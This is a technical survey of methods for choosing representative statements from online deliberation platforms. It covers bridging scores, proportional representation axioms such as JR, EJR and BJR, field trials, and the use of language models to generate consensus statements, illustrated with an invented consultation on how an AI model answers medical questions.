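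They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters on the first scale. X had published 71.5% of those near the middle of the second scale, but only 11.7% of those farthest from the middle. X might still not publish the missing notes if it used two scales, since their intercepts were low in both versions of the model and some may have been less helpful. But the one-scale model does hide why a note scored low, because it can't distinguish a note that splits people over institutions from a weakly partisan note with little appeal. Trust in institutions would be an obvious source of disagreement in a consultation about vaccine information.

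### Why ratings alone can't identify neutral

The example of the partisan note assumed that neutral was halfway between the camps. Suppose instead that right-wing raters are at 0 and left-wing raters are at −2. A note factor of 0.5 and an intercept of 1 still predict a 1 from the right and a 0 from the left. The predictions for the note that both sides liked don't change either, but the two notes now have the same intercept. Both versions fit the ratings perfectly, so the ratings can't be used to tell which is correct.

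Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, proved that this problem is general. If you subtract any number γ from every rater's position and add γ × *f*<sub>n</sub> to every note's intercept, the predicted ratings stay the same. For any two notes with different leanings, some value of γ reverses the order of their intercepts, so no method that uses only ratings is guaranteed to separate a note's quality from its ideology.

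In practice, the penalties on large values determine where the model places its neutral point. The penalty on large rater positions tends to center the scale on the average rater, and a separate penalty on large note intercepts counteracts this. Gamba and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, including that quality is unrelated to leaning, the model's neutral point falls between true neutral and the average rater. In their simulations with equal penalties, it was about halfway when the average rater was close to neutral. The model is guaranteed to rank notes correctly only if the average rater is exactly neutral.

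The theorem assumes a true neutral point, which may not exist for opinions about how AI should behave. Either way, if a consultation mostly attracts people who like AI, the scale will shift toward them, and statements that lean their way will appear to have more cross-camp support than they do.

Gamba and colleagues suggest using other information, such as expert ratings of some notes or whether a note cites sources. Another option is to require high approval from both sides, since a note that passes can't strongly favor either one. Preset groups like those on Remesh also add outside information, although the organizers then decide what counts as a side. Polis doesn't try to estimate quality, so the theorem doesn't invalidate its scores, but its groups still depend on who takes part.

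### Averaging over many splits

In *The Structure of Bridging* (February 2026), Blair, de Raaij and colleagues object to relying on any single division into groups. They first show that the minimum and the product reflect different ideas of bridging. Suppose a population consists of a group of 70 and a group of 30, and 60 of the 100 people approve of a statement. The minimum is highest if the approvers are spread in proportion, with 42 from the large group and 18 from the small one. The product is highest if 30 come from each group, which is everyone in the small group and 43% of the large one. Blair and colleagues call the first idea proportionality. They call the second connectivity, because equal numbers create the most pairs of approvers from opposite groups.

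Their alternative is to let every statement define its own pair of groups, the people who approve of it and the people who don't. The bridging score of statement *x* is its average over all these splits:

*B*(*x*) = (1/*m*) Σ<sub>y</sub> *b*(*a*<sub>x|y</sub>, *a*<sub>x|not y</sub>; *w*<sub>y</sub>)

There are *m* statements. The two rates are *x*'s approval among those who approve of *y* and among those who don't, *w*<sub>y</sub> is the share of people who approve of *y*, and *b* is the rule for combining the rates. Blair and colleagues proved that a score has this form if and only if it meets three conditions. The score can't depend on who the participants are, and it can't change when every participant is replaced with the same number of copies. Pooling two sets of statements must also give the average of the two sets' scores, weighted by the number of statements in each.

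They recommend two choices for *b*. One is "pairwise disagreement", 4*w*(1 − *w*)*a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>, where *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are the two groups' approval rates and *w* is the first group's share of people. This is the Polis product adjusted for group size. Averaged over all the splits, the score is proportional to a sum over every pair of people who approve of *x*, in which each pair adds the share of statements on which the two disagree.

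The other choice is the *p*-mean, (*wa*<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + (1 − *w*)*a*<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>. At *p* = 1, it equals overall approval. As *p* falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the lower of the two rates, as in max-min agreement.

In the invented example, again with random votes within each group, the lower-rate version gives U 0.57 and S 0.46. U wins because T is the only statement that separates C from everyone else, so C's reservations about U dominate only one of the splits. If C's members wrote six more statements like T, S would win. Averaging avoids choosing the groups but makes the result depend on which statements people write. Blair and colleagues accept that their approach needs the statements to reflect the population's divisions reasonably well, and they suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic statements.

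They tested the scores on surveys from two French presidential elections, in which voters could approve of as many candidates as they liked. In 2007, the centrist François Bayrou had 47% approval and came first on both of their scores. Their reconstruction of the Polis method placed him 11th out of 12 because of the way it happened to divide the voters. The test was slightly unfair to Polis, since Small and colleagues say it needs tens of statements to work well, and here there were only 12 candidates.

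Blair and colleagues then hid some of the votes to test whether the rankings would hold up. When they imitated Polis' routing and left only a small share of the votes visible, the Polis method's ranking was negatively correlated with its ranking from the full data. Their own scores stayed stable. The median Polis dataset in the public collection they used contains only 15.5% of the possible votes, which is in the range where the Polis method did badly. They think the clustering caused this, since every score depends on it and it is unreliable. Polis updates its groups gradually during a real conversation, while the reconstruction clustered everyone once at the end, so the live system might behave somewhat differently.

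Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these experimental results. Suppose there are 100 statements, each participant votes on 15% of them, and every statement has between 15% and 85% approval. By their formula, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that a statement's pairwise disagreement score is within 0.1 of its true value would take about two billion participants. This is a worst-case bound, and they say their estimates work well in practice.

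They also applied the scores to a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 participants and 54 statements. Each score had a different winner:

- **Polis:** customers will have to pay more and may go out less (59% approval)
- ***p*-mean, lower-rate version:** no business should be able to pay less than a livable wage (63%)
- **Pairwise disagreement:** the measure is "a good if imperfect start" on income inequality (72%)

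Blair and colleagues argue that the statement that the *p*-mean ranks first has the most evenly spread support. No independent measure of bridging exists to check this against, and a city council that asked for the public's common ground would get a different answer from each score.

### A trial with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

From April to July 2024, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organizations, to use bridging in a much harder setting. Around 100 people first took part in separate dialogues for Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. About 120 then joined a dialogue across all three groups.

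The team made Palestinian citizens of Israel a third group because they may not fully identify with either the Israeli or the Palestinian side, and a two-way split could have marginalized them. As a separate group, they could keep a statement's score low even if everyone else liked it. The team also expected unequal turnout and didn't want to turn people away, so it needed a score that didn't depend on how many people took part from each group.

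Konya and colleagues selected statements that passed at least one of two tests. The first required max-min agreement above a threshold. The second required a high intercept and a factor near zero in a fitted Community Notes model. A language model then condensed the selected statements into a few clearer ones, which local language experts and representatives of each side reviewed. Finally, the participants voted on all the condensed statements, so no votes had to be predicted at this stage.

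It produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in every group, and five messages to residents of the region, each with at least 84%. "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" had 92% agreement in its least supportive group. The figures ranged from 84%, for demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion, to 96%, for recognizing both peoples' right to self-determination.

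These numbers are high for a joint list drawn up during a war. But the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, and the team stresses that they don't represent Israelis and Palestinians in general. The team also didn't compare this way of choosing statements with another. A list of the most popular statements overall might have done just as well with people who already wanted common ground. The team published only some of its results and gave no separate figures for each side, so outsiders can't check how much difference the bridging scores made.

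Participants also ranked the demands, and the results again depended partly on the scoring method. The ceasefire demand came first under both of the team's methods, but "Recognize both sides' trauma" came second under instant runoff and last under the Dowdall score. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place rankings. The Dowdall score gives one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third for a third and so on.

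### Protection for minorities or a veto

The main argument for bridging is that it prevents a large group from getting its way through size alone. In the invented example, P has 63 approvals, one more than S, but almost all of them come from A, and P gets zero on both bridging scores. If A doubled in size, P's lead over S in total approvals would grow from 1 to 25, but its bridging scores would stay at zero.

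This protection covers only the groups that the method recognizes. If C is merged into B, U's max-min agreement rises from 0.4 to 0.775, and the score barely reflects the reservations of C's members. A minority that is spread across several groups, or too small to form its own cluster, also lacks this protection.

Protection for a group that the method does recognize can amount to a veto. The Computational Democracy Project says that a single small group united against a statement can deny it a high score even if every other group supports it unanimously, and presents this as a feature. But in the invented example, six people in C are enough to put U behind S on max-min agreement, although U has 85 approvals and S has 62. Blocking a statement also favors the developer's existing choice, because an AI assistant has to respond to medical questions somehow, and that choice stands if no rule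 gets through.

The veto can be softened by using the product or a moderate α, or limited according to the group's size. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) takes the second approach, building on the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A tenth of the voters can rule out roughly a tenth of the alternatives, so C could block the options it likes least but not everything it has doubts about. This requires people to compare alternatives, whereas agree and disagree votes record only whether they accept each one.

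Blair and colleagues point out that researchers disagree on whether opposition should count for more or less when it is concentrated in one group. Suppose 60 out of 100 people approve of a statement, 30 from each of two groups. If the groups have 70 and 30 members, all the opponents are in the larger group and the Polis score is 0.43. If each group has 50 members, the opponents are evenly split and the score is 0.36. Someone who thinks of bridging as broad appeal might want the 50-50 case to score lower, since its opponents are more diverse, while someone who worries about alienating a whole group would want the opposite. Pairwise disagreement gives both cases the same score, so it favors neither view.

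The other common objection is that bland statements score highest. Konya and colleagues accept this after their work with the peacebuilders. They say people on different sides agree more easily on abstract or bland statements than on specific ones, so scores based only on agreement may favor bland statements. They propose measuring how concrete a statement is and combining that with the bridging score.

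*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) offers some evidence against the objection. It compared the ambiguity of statements in four Polis datasets with the lower of their agreement rates in two opinion groups, and found no significant relationship in any dataset. It suggests that a vague proposal may fail to reassure its opponents while dampening its supporters' enthusiasm. People are therefore less likely to be able to win a bridging contest just by being vague. But a clear statement can still be bland. "Say how sure it is" isn't very ambiguous, and it wins on the Polis score without settling whether the assistant should answer the question.

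The peacebuilders' results are mixed on this point. A demand to end settlement expansion is not bland, and it reached 84% agreement in every group, but that was the lowest figure of the ten statements. Participants may also notice what a list of common ground leaves out. *It Takes Three to Converse* cites a randomized trial in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a social choice algorithm's summary than by Polis's.

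## Selecting a set of statements that represents people in proportion

A bridging score is calculated for each statement separately, so the four highest-scoring statements could all make the same point. To represent people in proportion, a method also has to take into account who already approves of a statement on the slate.

### Why the most approved statements can leave people out

Halpern and colleagues observed that choosing a slate of statements is like electing a committee. The simplest rule is approval voting, which picks the *k* statements with the most approvals. Polis' list of the most supported statements works the same way.

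This can leave a large minority with nothing, as in the earlier case of a public split 51 to 49. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a 60-40 split in which each side approves of its own ten statements. A proportional slate of ten would include six of the larger group's statements and four of the smaller group's.

Something similar happens with real votes. Halpern and colleagues combined votes from two Reddit forums, r/politics and r/Conservative, and selected ten of 2,135 comments. About 60% of the voters approved of at least seven of the ten most popular comments, while about a quarter approved of at most one.

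Proportional approval voting (PAV), which dates from 1895, gives less credit for each additional statement that the same person approves of. A slate earns one point for the first statement a person approves of, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on, and PAV picks the slate with the most points. In the 60-40 example, the larger group's first statement adds 60 points, its second 30 and its third 20. The smaller group's first three add 40, 20 and 13.3. Six of the ten largest gains come from the larger group's statements and four from the smaller group's, so a slate of ten is proportional. On the Reddit votes, a version of PAV cut the share of voters with at most one approved comment from about 25% to under 10%, but it also cut the share who approved of seven or more from 60% to about 40%.

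### Justified representation

If a slate of *k* statements represents *n* people equally, each statement stands for *n*/*k* people. Justified representation (JR) uses this number as the minimum size for a group to be guaranteed some representation. If at least *n*/*k* people all approve of the same statement, at least one of them must approve of a statement on the slate.

In the invented example, with 100 people and a slate of four, 25 people are enough to earn a claim. The exact threshold is a convention. Brill and Peters (2023) use *n*/*k* in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* but mention *n*/(*k* + 1) as an alternative, which would lower the threshold to 20.

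Suppose each of the five statements also has one paraphrase, which gets the same votes and ratings. A slate of U ("say how sure it is"), S ("always say it is not a doctor") and a paraphrase of each satisfies JR, because only 15 people reject U and so every group of 25 includes someone who approves it. But the slate leaves out the main dispute, over whether to answer medical questions at all.

A second weakness of JR is that a person who approves of one statement on the slate no longer counts toward any group's claim to another. JR therefore also allows a slate of P ("answer directly and cite sources"), R ("decline and refer to a doctor"), a paraphrase of R, and T ("answer in line with the user's faith"), which gives one statement to the 60 people in A and three to the other 40.

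### Balanced justified representation

Fish and colleagues proposed balanced justified representation (BJR) to deal with both problems. It uses ratings, and it limits how many people each statement can stand for. A slate satisfies BJR if there is some way to match every person to one statement on it, with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down), such that no group *G*, statement *x* and threshold θ meet all of these conditions:

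- *G* has at least *n*/*k* members.
- Everyone in *G* rates *x* at θ or higher.
- Everyone in *G* rates the statement they are matched to below θ.

The statement *x* can be any statement on the topic, whether or not a participant wrote it.

The slate of U, S and their paraphrases violates BJR. In B, 27 people rate R at 6, and none of them rates anything on the slate above 3. With R as *x* and 6 as the threshold, they are a large enough group to object, however people are matched. The 60 people in A can make the same objection about P.

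If people had only approved or rejected each statement instead of rating it, the same slate would have satisfied BJR, because an even matching could give at least 85 people a statement they approve of. Polis doesn't collect ratings, so a Polis conversation couldn't reveal this violation.

Requiring an even matching rules out the slate that gives three statements to 40 people. P can represent only 25 members of A, so the other 35 must be matched to statements they reject.

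The table compares four slates. It also includes extended justified representation (EJR), a stronger version of JR explained below. JR and EJR use the approvals, and BJR uses the ratings.

| Slate of four | JR | EJR | BJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, S and a paraphrase of each | Yes | Yes | No |
| P, R, a paraphrase of R, and T | Yes | No | No |
| P, R, U and S | Yes | Yes | No |
| P, a paraphrase of P, R, and U | Yes | Yes | Yes |

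BJR requires P to appear twice, because the number of places a view gets is supposed to show how many people hold it. Fish and colleagues deliberately allow repeats for this reason. A slate of P, R, U and S might look the most informative, but it would match 35 people in A to a statement they like less than P. BJR leaves the fourth place open, so S or T could take it instead of U.

C's ten people are too few to be entitled to T on a slate of four. When *k* reaches 10, *n*/*k* falls to ten, and BJR requires T because no other statement gets a 6 from any of them. JR still wouldn't require T on a slate that included U, because four of the ten approve of U.

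The common threshold θ is needed because a simpler rule, which lets a group object whenever all its members prefer *x* to what they have, might leave no acceptable slate. Fish and colleagues give an example with six people, three places on the slate, and cyclic preferences. Whichever statements are chosen, two people would both prefer the same alternative to what they have.

BJR assumes that each statement expresses a whole viewpoint, so one good match is enough to represent a person. This assumption fits a survey in which everyone sums up their position in a paragraph, but it fits less well when statements are short and cover different aspects of a question, as most do on Polis. Someone in A could reasonably want both P and U in the assistant's rules, and matching them to P alone ignores that they also want U.

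### Stronger versions based on approvals

Under EJR, larger groups can claim more than one statement. If at least ℓ × *n*/*k* people all approve of the same ℓ statements, at least one of those people must approve of at least ℓ statements on the slate. In the invented example, 54 people in A approve of both P and U, which is more than the 50 needed to claim two statements. Each of them approves of only one statement on the slate of P, R, a paraphrase of R, and T, so that slate violates EJR.

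Fish and colleagues argue that EJR is a poor fit for summarizing opinions because it can favor vague statements. In their example, two people are choosing two statements. Each person has a detailed statement of their own view, which they rate at 3 and the other person rates at 0. Both people rate two less specific statements at 2. EJR, when extended to ratings, adds up each person's ratings across the slate. The less specific pair gives each person 4 and the detailed pair gives each person 3, so EJR rules out the detailed pair. BJR requires the detailed pair, because it lets each person be matched to a statement they rate at 3.

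BJR implies JR, but BJR and EJR don't imply each other. There are many other conditions of this kind, and *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes the list as continuously expanding.

One of the more practical criteria is EJR+, from Brill and Peters. Checking whether a slate satisfies EJR can be infeasible because there are so many possible groups. EJR also requires a group to agree on several statements, and large groups that do so seem to be uncommon in simulated elections. Under EJR+, a group has to agree on only one statement that isn't on the slate. The slate fails if that statement has at least ℓ × *n*/*k* supporters who each approve of fewer than ℓ statements on the slate. Checking this takes only a count for each missing statement and each value of ℓ.

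The definition also leads to a simple procedure for building a slate. It starts with the largest claims, adds any statement whose supporters have a valid one, and works down to single-statement claims. With the five original statements and *k* = 4, nobody can claim four places, since no statement has 100 supporters. U's 85 supporters are more than the 75 needed at the next level, so U goes on the slate. P is next, because 63 people support it and none has two approved statements yet. S, with 62 supporters, would also have qualified. After that, no missing statement has enough supporters with a claim, so the procedure stops with two places unfilled.

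R doesn't get one of the first two places because at least 24 of its 27 supporters also approve of U. Even EJR+, one of the stricter conditions that use only approvals, doesn't require the slate to include a statement that 27 people rate at 6. An organizer who wants the slate to show the main disagreement therefore has good reason to ask for ratings, or to use the two spare places for that disagreement.

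### Guarantees when each person votes on few statements

All of these definitions assume that every participant has voted on every statement. Halpern and colleagues asked how many participants a platform needs if each one votes on only a small batch.

They first proved that a platform can't practically decide in advance which statements each person will see. Suppose a slate has two places. Half the people approve only of statement X, and the other half approve of both Y and Z. All three have 50% support, but a slate of Y and Z leaves half the people without a statement they approve of, so X has to be included. The platform can't tell X from the others unless it shows the same person at least two of the three. If it doesn't know which three matter, it has to show people a large share of all possible pairs of statements.

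Larger slates can require larger combinations. Halpern and colleagues showed that, for some slate sizes, the number of participants needed to guarantee JR with a fixed plan grows at least as fast as *m*<sup>11</sup>, where *m* is the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the number of statements multiplies the number of participants needed by 2,048.

Their solution is to choose what to show based on earlier votes, using PAV. The method has four steps:

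1. Start with any *k* statements as a provisional slate.
2. Show new participants the whole slate plus a few other statements, and estimate how many PAV points each of the others would add.
3. Add the best one and drop the statement whose removal costs the least.
4. Repeat until no remaining statement would add much.

Each participant has to vote on more than *k* statements, because the value of a new statement to a person depends on which statements on the slate they already approve of. With high probability, the result satisfies EJR after a number of participants that grows as *mk*<sup>6</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of statements, *m*, slightly more than doubles this number of participants.

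The number of participants required is still impractically large. For the 197 statements in Taiwan's Uber consultation, with each participant voting on 20 of them, guaranteeing a slate of five with 95% confidence would require up to 4.3 billion participants under the formula. A weaker guarantee, in which groups must be twice as large to be entitled to representation, would require up to about 13 million. Brill and Peters adapted their own procedure to the same setting and reduced *k*<sup>6</sup> to *k*<sup>4</sup>, a factor of 25 for a slate of five, ignoring constants, while also guaranteeing the stronger EJR+.

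These are worst-case bounds, and the methods need far fewer people in practice. Halpern and colleagues tested theirs on 13 Polis datasets with slates of five, seven and ten, using 87 to 1,000 participants who each voted on 20 statements. They filled in the missing votes beforehand so that they could simulate any participant's vote on any statement. An improved version, which reuses old votes and shows promising statements more often, passed a test that is sufficient to establish EJR in 83% of cases. Approval voting failed the test in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote. A slate that fails may still satisfy EJR, but adding one more statement would have helped many poorly represented people.

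They also removed every statement with more than 60% approval before the test, because statements that nearly everyone likes make EJR easy to satisfy. They suggest that organizers might do the same to learn about controversial issues too. In the invented example, this would remove U, S and P, even though 37 people reject P and it is one side of the main dispute. A filter based on disagreement between groups would be safer.

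To use the method, a platform would have to let it control at least some of the routing. The method's guarantee would also not cover late statements unless enough people voted on them, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a submission deadline.

*Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) needs far fewer questions because it assumes that all opinions lie on a line and that each person approves of exactly the statements within some interval. The platform can ask whether a person's approved statements all fall between two given points, which rules out many statements at once. The expected number of questions per person depends on the size of the slate and the number of political camps, but not on the number of statements. The selected slate always satisfies a condition somewhat weaker than EJR+. However, the main line of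 disagreement in the Uber consultation captured only 22% of the variation in votes, so a single line would model it poorly.

### Covering as many people as possible

Lindeboom and colleagues, in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, drop proportionality and maximize coverage, the share of people who approve of at least one statement on the slate. In the invented example, P, R and T together cover at least 97 people, so T can easily be included in a slate of four even though C is too small to have a claim under BJR. Adding a second version of P would not increase coverage.

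Their basic algorithm repeatedly adds the statement that covers the most people not yet covered. With complete votes, this always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, assuming the famous computer science conjecture that P and NP differ. When selecting eight statements from each of 18 Polis datasets, the better of their two algorithms covered 6.3% more people on average than approval voting and 8.6% more than a version of PAV.

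The gap between theory and practice is even larger here. To guarantee nearly the same result on the Uber data with the second algorithm, each participant would have to vote on about 700 million batches of 20 statements. In simulations across the Polis datasets, five batches per participant were enough for about 95% of the coverage that the algorithm achieved with complete votes. But five batches is 100 votes, and people in the Uber consultation cast about 11 on average. A single batch of 20 is a more realistic request, and it usually gave 85 to 95%. That fell to 70 to 80% if one vote in ten was wrong.

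Coverage suits an organizer who wants participants to see that they were heard, or who will use the slate to start a discussion. It works less well for showing a developer how common each view is, because a view held by 60 people and one held by ten can each get one statement.

### A comparison on questions about protest

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, by Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, compares the main approaches on six questions from Remesh dialogues about protest and the right to assemble. Each question had 105 to 307 US participants and about as many answers. Two questions were "controversial", meaning that more than 20% of participants approved of none of five randomly chosen answers. That share was below 5% for the other four, which were "consensual".

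They tested approval voting, max-min agreement across political groups, a rule that spreads the slate across different voting patterns, and approximate versions of JR and BJR. They also added their own rule, DiverseBJR, which is meant to avoid near-duplicates while keeping BJR's balance. The table shows which rules generally did best on the controversial questions.

| Measure | Best rule |
|---|---|
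| Share of participants with no approved answer | DiverseBJR, for slates of two or three |
| The same share in the median political group | DiverseBJR, for slates of two or three |
| Highest max-min agreement of any selected answer | Max-min agreement |
| How well the slate covers the range of voting patterns | The spreading rule |
| Share of near-duplicates on the slate | The spreading rule |

The last three results mostly follow from the rules' design, since each rule scored best on the measure it optimizes. The first two are more interesting. Approval voting represented people about as well as a random selection, or worse. Max-min agreement did better than approval voting but usually left out more people than the proportional rules. The proportional rules' advantage was greatest on very small slates, and on medium-sized ones the spreading rule sometimes did better than both JR and BJR.

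A proportional rule helped much less on the consensual questions. Most answers had wide support, so max-min agreement also represented people well, and it generally covered the range of voting patterns better than BJR on medium and large slates. An organizer therefore has the most reason to choose a proportional rule when the question is divisive and the slate is short.

Two controversial questions are a small sample, and the BJR results need careful interpretation. Remesh's data contains approvals rather than ratings, so this version of BJR could check whether the matching was balanced but not whether people felt strongly about something else. It would have accepted the slate of U, S and their paraphrases. The paper's definition of BJR is also stricter than the original, although the team ran a greedy approximation.

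Most of the votes were Remesh's predictions, and a predicted chance of agreement above 50% counted as approval. If the predictions overstate agreement, representing everyone looks easier than it is. Hafid and colleagues repeated the test with real votes from a UK study, in which groups of five people had rated one another's opinions. The proportional rules again beat approval voting on slates of two or more. But the UK data had no political labels, so it couldn't confirm the advantage over bridging. It also tested only choices among five opinions, which most organizers could make without a voting rule.

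### What proportionality costs

An organizer may want a slate that is both proportional and high on another score, such as bridging. Revel and colleagues measure the conflict between these goals with the "price of JR", which is the highest total score of any slate divided by the highest total score of any slate that satisfies JR. A price of 1 means that a slate can satisfy JR and still have the highest possible total score.

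With max-min agreement, the price can be as high as *k*. On a slate of ten, for instance, nine factions might each claim a place for a statement that scores zero, leaving only one place for a bridging statement. If participants fall into γ groups, each with at least one statement that all its members approve of, the price is at most *k*/(*k* − γ). With three groups and eight places, the price is at most 1.6.

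Revel and colleagues then selected eight answers to each of ten questions from the same Remesh dialogues about protest. They used three scores: the number of approvals; max-min agreement among left, center and right; and a text classifier's rating of qualities such as respect, nuance and reasoning.

| Score | Satisfied JR anyway | Left out without JR | Left out with JR | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
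| Approvals | 30% of questions | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Max-min agreement | 50% | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifier | 100% | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

Choosing by max-min agreement violated justified representation (JR) on half the questions, and fixing this lowered the score by about 6%. Requiring JR reduced the share of people left out in all three political groups, although the method never used political labels.

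The prices are probably overstated. The classifier's slates already satisfied JR on every question, so its true price was 1. The measured 1.18 comes from the approximate algorithm, which first picks statements to satisfy JR and only then uses the score. The classifier's good results on representation are less certain because, as Revel and colleagues point out, Remesh may predict more agreement with longer answers, which also tend to get higher classifier scores.

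Requiring JR lowered scores only a little, partly because the algorithm never needed more than two of the eight places to satisfy it. That left at least six for the highest-scoring answers.

The price of BJR can be much higher. In the invented example, the best slate of four by max-min agreement is S, U and their paraphrases, with a total of 1.8. This slate already satisfies JR, so the price of JR is 1. BJR requires P twice and R once, and each of these scores zero because at least one group rejects it completely. Even with S in the fourth place, the total is only 0.5, so the price of BJR is 3.6 out of a possible 4.

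## Having a language model write the statements

The voting rules described so far can only pick statements that somebody wrote. If 25 people share a view but none of them expressed it well, the slate can't represent them well. A language model can write new statements, but nobody can prove much about what it will write.

Fish and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee for a model that answers two kinds of query perfectly, and test a real model separately. They describe the proofs as "future-proof" because a better model can replace the old one without new mathematics. However, the proofs don't cover answers that are only nearly perfect, a gap that Boehmer and colleagues later worked on.

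### The two queries

Let *u*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) be the rating that participant *i* would give statement *x*. The discriminative query returns this rating:

DISC(*i*, *x*) = *u*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)

The participant usually hasn't seen *x*, so a real model has to predict the rating from what that person wrote and how they rated other statements.

The generative query takes a group of people *G* and a rank *r*:

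GEN(*G*, *r*) = the statement *x* with the highest possible *r*-th highest rating in *G*

A statement's score is the *r*-th highest rating it gets from the group. The query returns the statement with the highest score of all possible statements on the topic, and it can break ties in any way.

The rank sets how widely a statement must appeal. The table shows what the query could return for all 100 people in the invented example if only the five original statements were available.

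| Rank | Possible answers | Rating at that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | P, R or T | 6 |
| 25 | P or R | 6 |
| 60 | P | 6 |
| 85 | U | 3 |
| 100 | Any of the five | 1 |

As the rank rises, the choice shifts from statements that a few people love to statements that nearly everyone can accept. At rank 100, only the lowest rating counts, and each of the five statements has someone who gives it a 1.

### Process 1, step by step

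Process 1 builds a slate of *k* statements for *n* people:

1. Put all the participants in a pool and start with an empty slate.
2. Call GEN(pool, *n*/*k*) and add the resulting statement to the slate.
3. Use DISC to get everyone in the pool's rating of that statement. Match the *n*/*k* people with the highest ratings to it and take them out of the pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the slate has *k* statements.

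If *n*/*k* isn't a whole number, the query uses the next whole number up, and some rounds remove one more person than others. With 102 people and four places, the first two rounds remove 26 people each and the last two remove 25.

In the invented example with *k* = 4, each statement has to represent 25 people. P ("answer directly and cite sources") has 60 ratings of 6 and R ("decline and refer to a doctor") has 27. They tie in the first round because the query compares statements only by their 25th-highest rating, which is 6 for both. No new statement could beat them, because 6 is the top of the scale. Suppose the query returns P in the first round and again in the second, when the two are still tied.

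| Round | Statement | People matched to it | People left in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 25 from A | 35 from A, 30 from B, 10 from C |
| 2 | P | 25 from A | 10 from A, 30 from B, 10 from C |
| 3 | R | 25 from B | 10 from A, 5 from B, 10 from C |
| 4 | A new statement | The remaining 25 | Nobody |

By the third round, only ten people in the pool rate P at 6, so R wins. If the query had returned R earlier, the slate would have been the same, and so would the mix of people in the last 25.

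In the last round, however, the pool has 25 people and the rank is 25, so the query maximizes the lowest rating in the pool. The ten people from A want direct answers, two of the five from B want the assistant to decline, and C's members want answers in line with the user's faith. Each of the five original statements gets a 1 from somebody. A model could do better by writing something like "be open about its limits and respect the user's values", which all 25 might rate at 3. T ("answer in line with the user's faith") would lose to this statement, even though ten people rate it 6, because the other 15 reject it.

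So C makes up 40% of the last bloc but gets a statement that hardly reflects its main concern. Process 1 pools small groups with whoever is left over, and the more they disagree, the blander their shared statement is likely to be. The ten people from A lose less because P is already on the slate. An organizer who published this slate would have to explain that the fourth statement is a compromise among three groups, or readers might take it for the view of a real bloc.

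The whole run takes four generative queries and 250 discriminative ones, because the pool shrinks from 100 to 75, 50 and 25.

### Why the slate satisfies BJR

Balanced justified representation (BJR) fails if at least *n*/*k* people all rate the same statement at θ or higher but all rate their matched statements below θ. Process 1 provably prevents this.

Suppose a group of at least *n*/*k* people all rate some statement *y* at θ or higher. Process 1 eventually matches everybody, so there is a first round in which it matches a member of this group. The whole group is still in the pool when that round starts, so the *n*/*k*-th highest rating of *y* in the pool is at least θ. The query returns the statement whose *n*/*k*-th highest rating is greatest, so that rating is also at least θ. The process matches the statement to the people who rate it highest, and all of them therefore rate it at θ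 or higher. At least one of them belongs to the group, so the group has no valid objection.

The argument works for every possible *y*, including statements nobody has thought of. It also shows that BJR guarantees little to the rest of the group. Once Process 1 matches one of R's 27 supporters to R, the other 26 can no longer object together that R is missing, even if some of them are matched to the compromise.

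### Queries that see only some of the people

A generative query has to include information about everyone in the pool, often hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) per person. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o, which could take in 128,000 tokens at a time, enough for 256 people at 500 tokens each. They therefore asked what happens if each query can cover at most *t* people.

If *t* is at most (*n*/*k*)(1 − 1/*k*), no procedure can guarantee BJR, however many queries it makes. With 100 people and four places, this limit is 18 people. Suppose everyone approves of one popular statement, but every set of up to 18 people also has a statement that only they approve of. A query about 18 people can correctly return their private statement, since all of them approve of it. Four private statements cover at most 72 people. The other 28 approve of nothing on the slate, although they all approve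 of the popular statement and there are enough of them to claim a place.

Queries about sets of *n*/*k* people are enough in principle, because a procedure could query every possible set of 25 people and use discriminative queries to find the best result. But there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> such sets, which is far too many to query in practice.

Somewhat larger queries don't solve this. If each query covers an eighth of the participants, a procedure that guarantees BJR needs at least (2/*k*)*e*<sup>n/(12k)</sup> queries. For a slate of ten, the minimum is about 830 queries with 1,000 people and 3.5 million with 2,000.

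The proof again uses narrow statements to keep queries from finding popular ones. With 1,000 people and ten places, each person is randomly assigned one of five colors, and everyone with the same color shares a popular statement. Every set of 50 people also has its own private statements. A query about 125 people includes about 25 of each color, so a private statement can usually please more of them than a popular one. Ten private statements please at most 500 people. The other 500 have only five colors, so at least 100 of them share one, and those 100 can claim a place for their popular statement.

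Fish and colleagues call these examples contrived. Real opinions have some structure, and there is no reason to expect any 50 people picked at random to share a view that nobody else holds.

### Sampling when opinions have structure

They measure structure with the VC dimension, a concept from machine learning theory. The VC dimension *d* is the size of the largest set of people in which, for every possible subset, there is a statement that everyone in the subset rates above some threshold and everyone else in the set rates below it.

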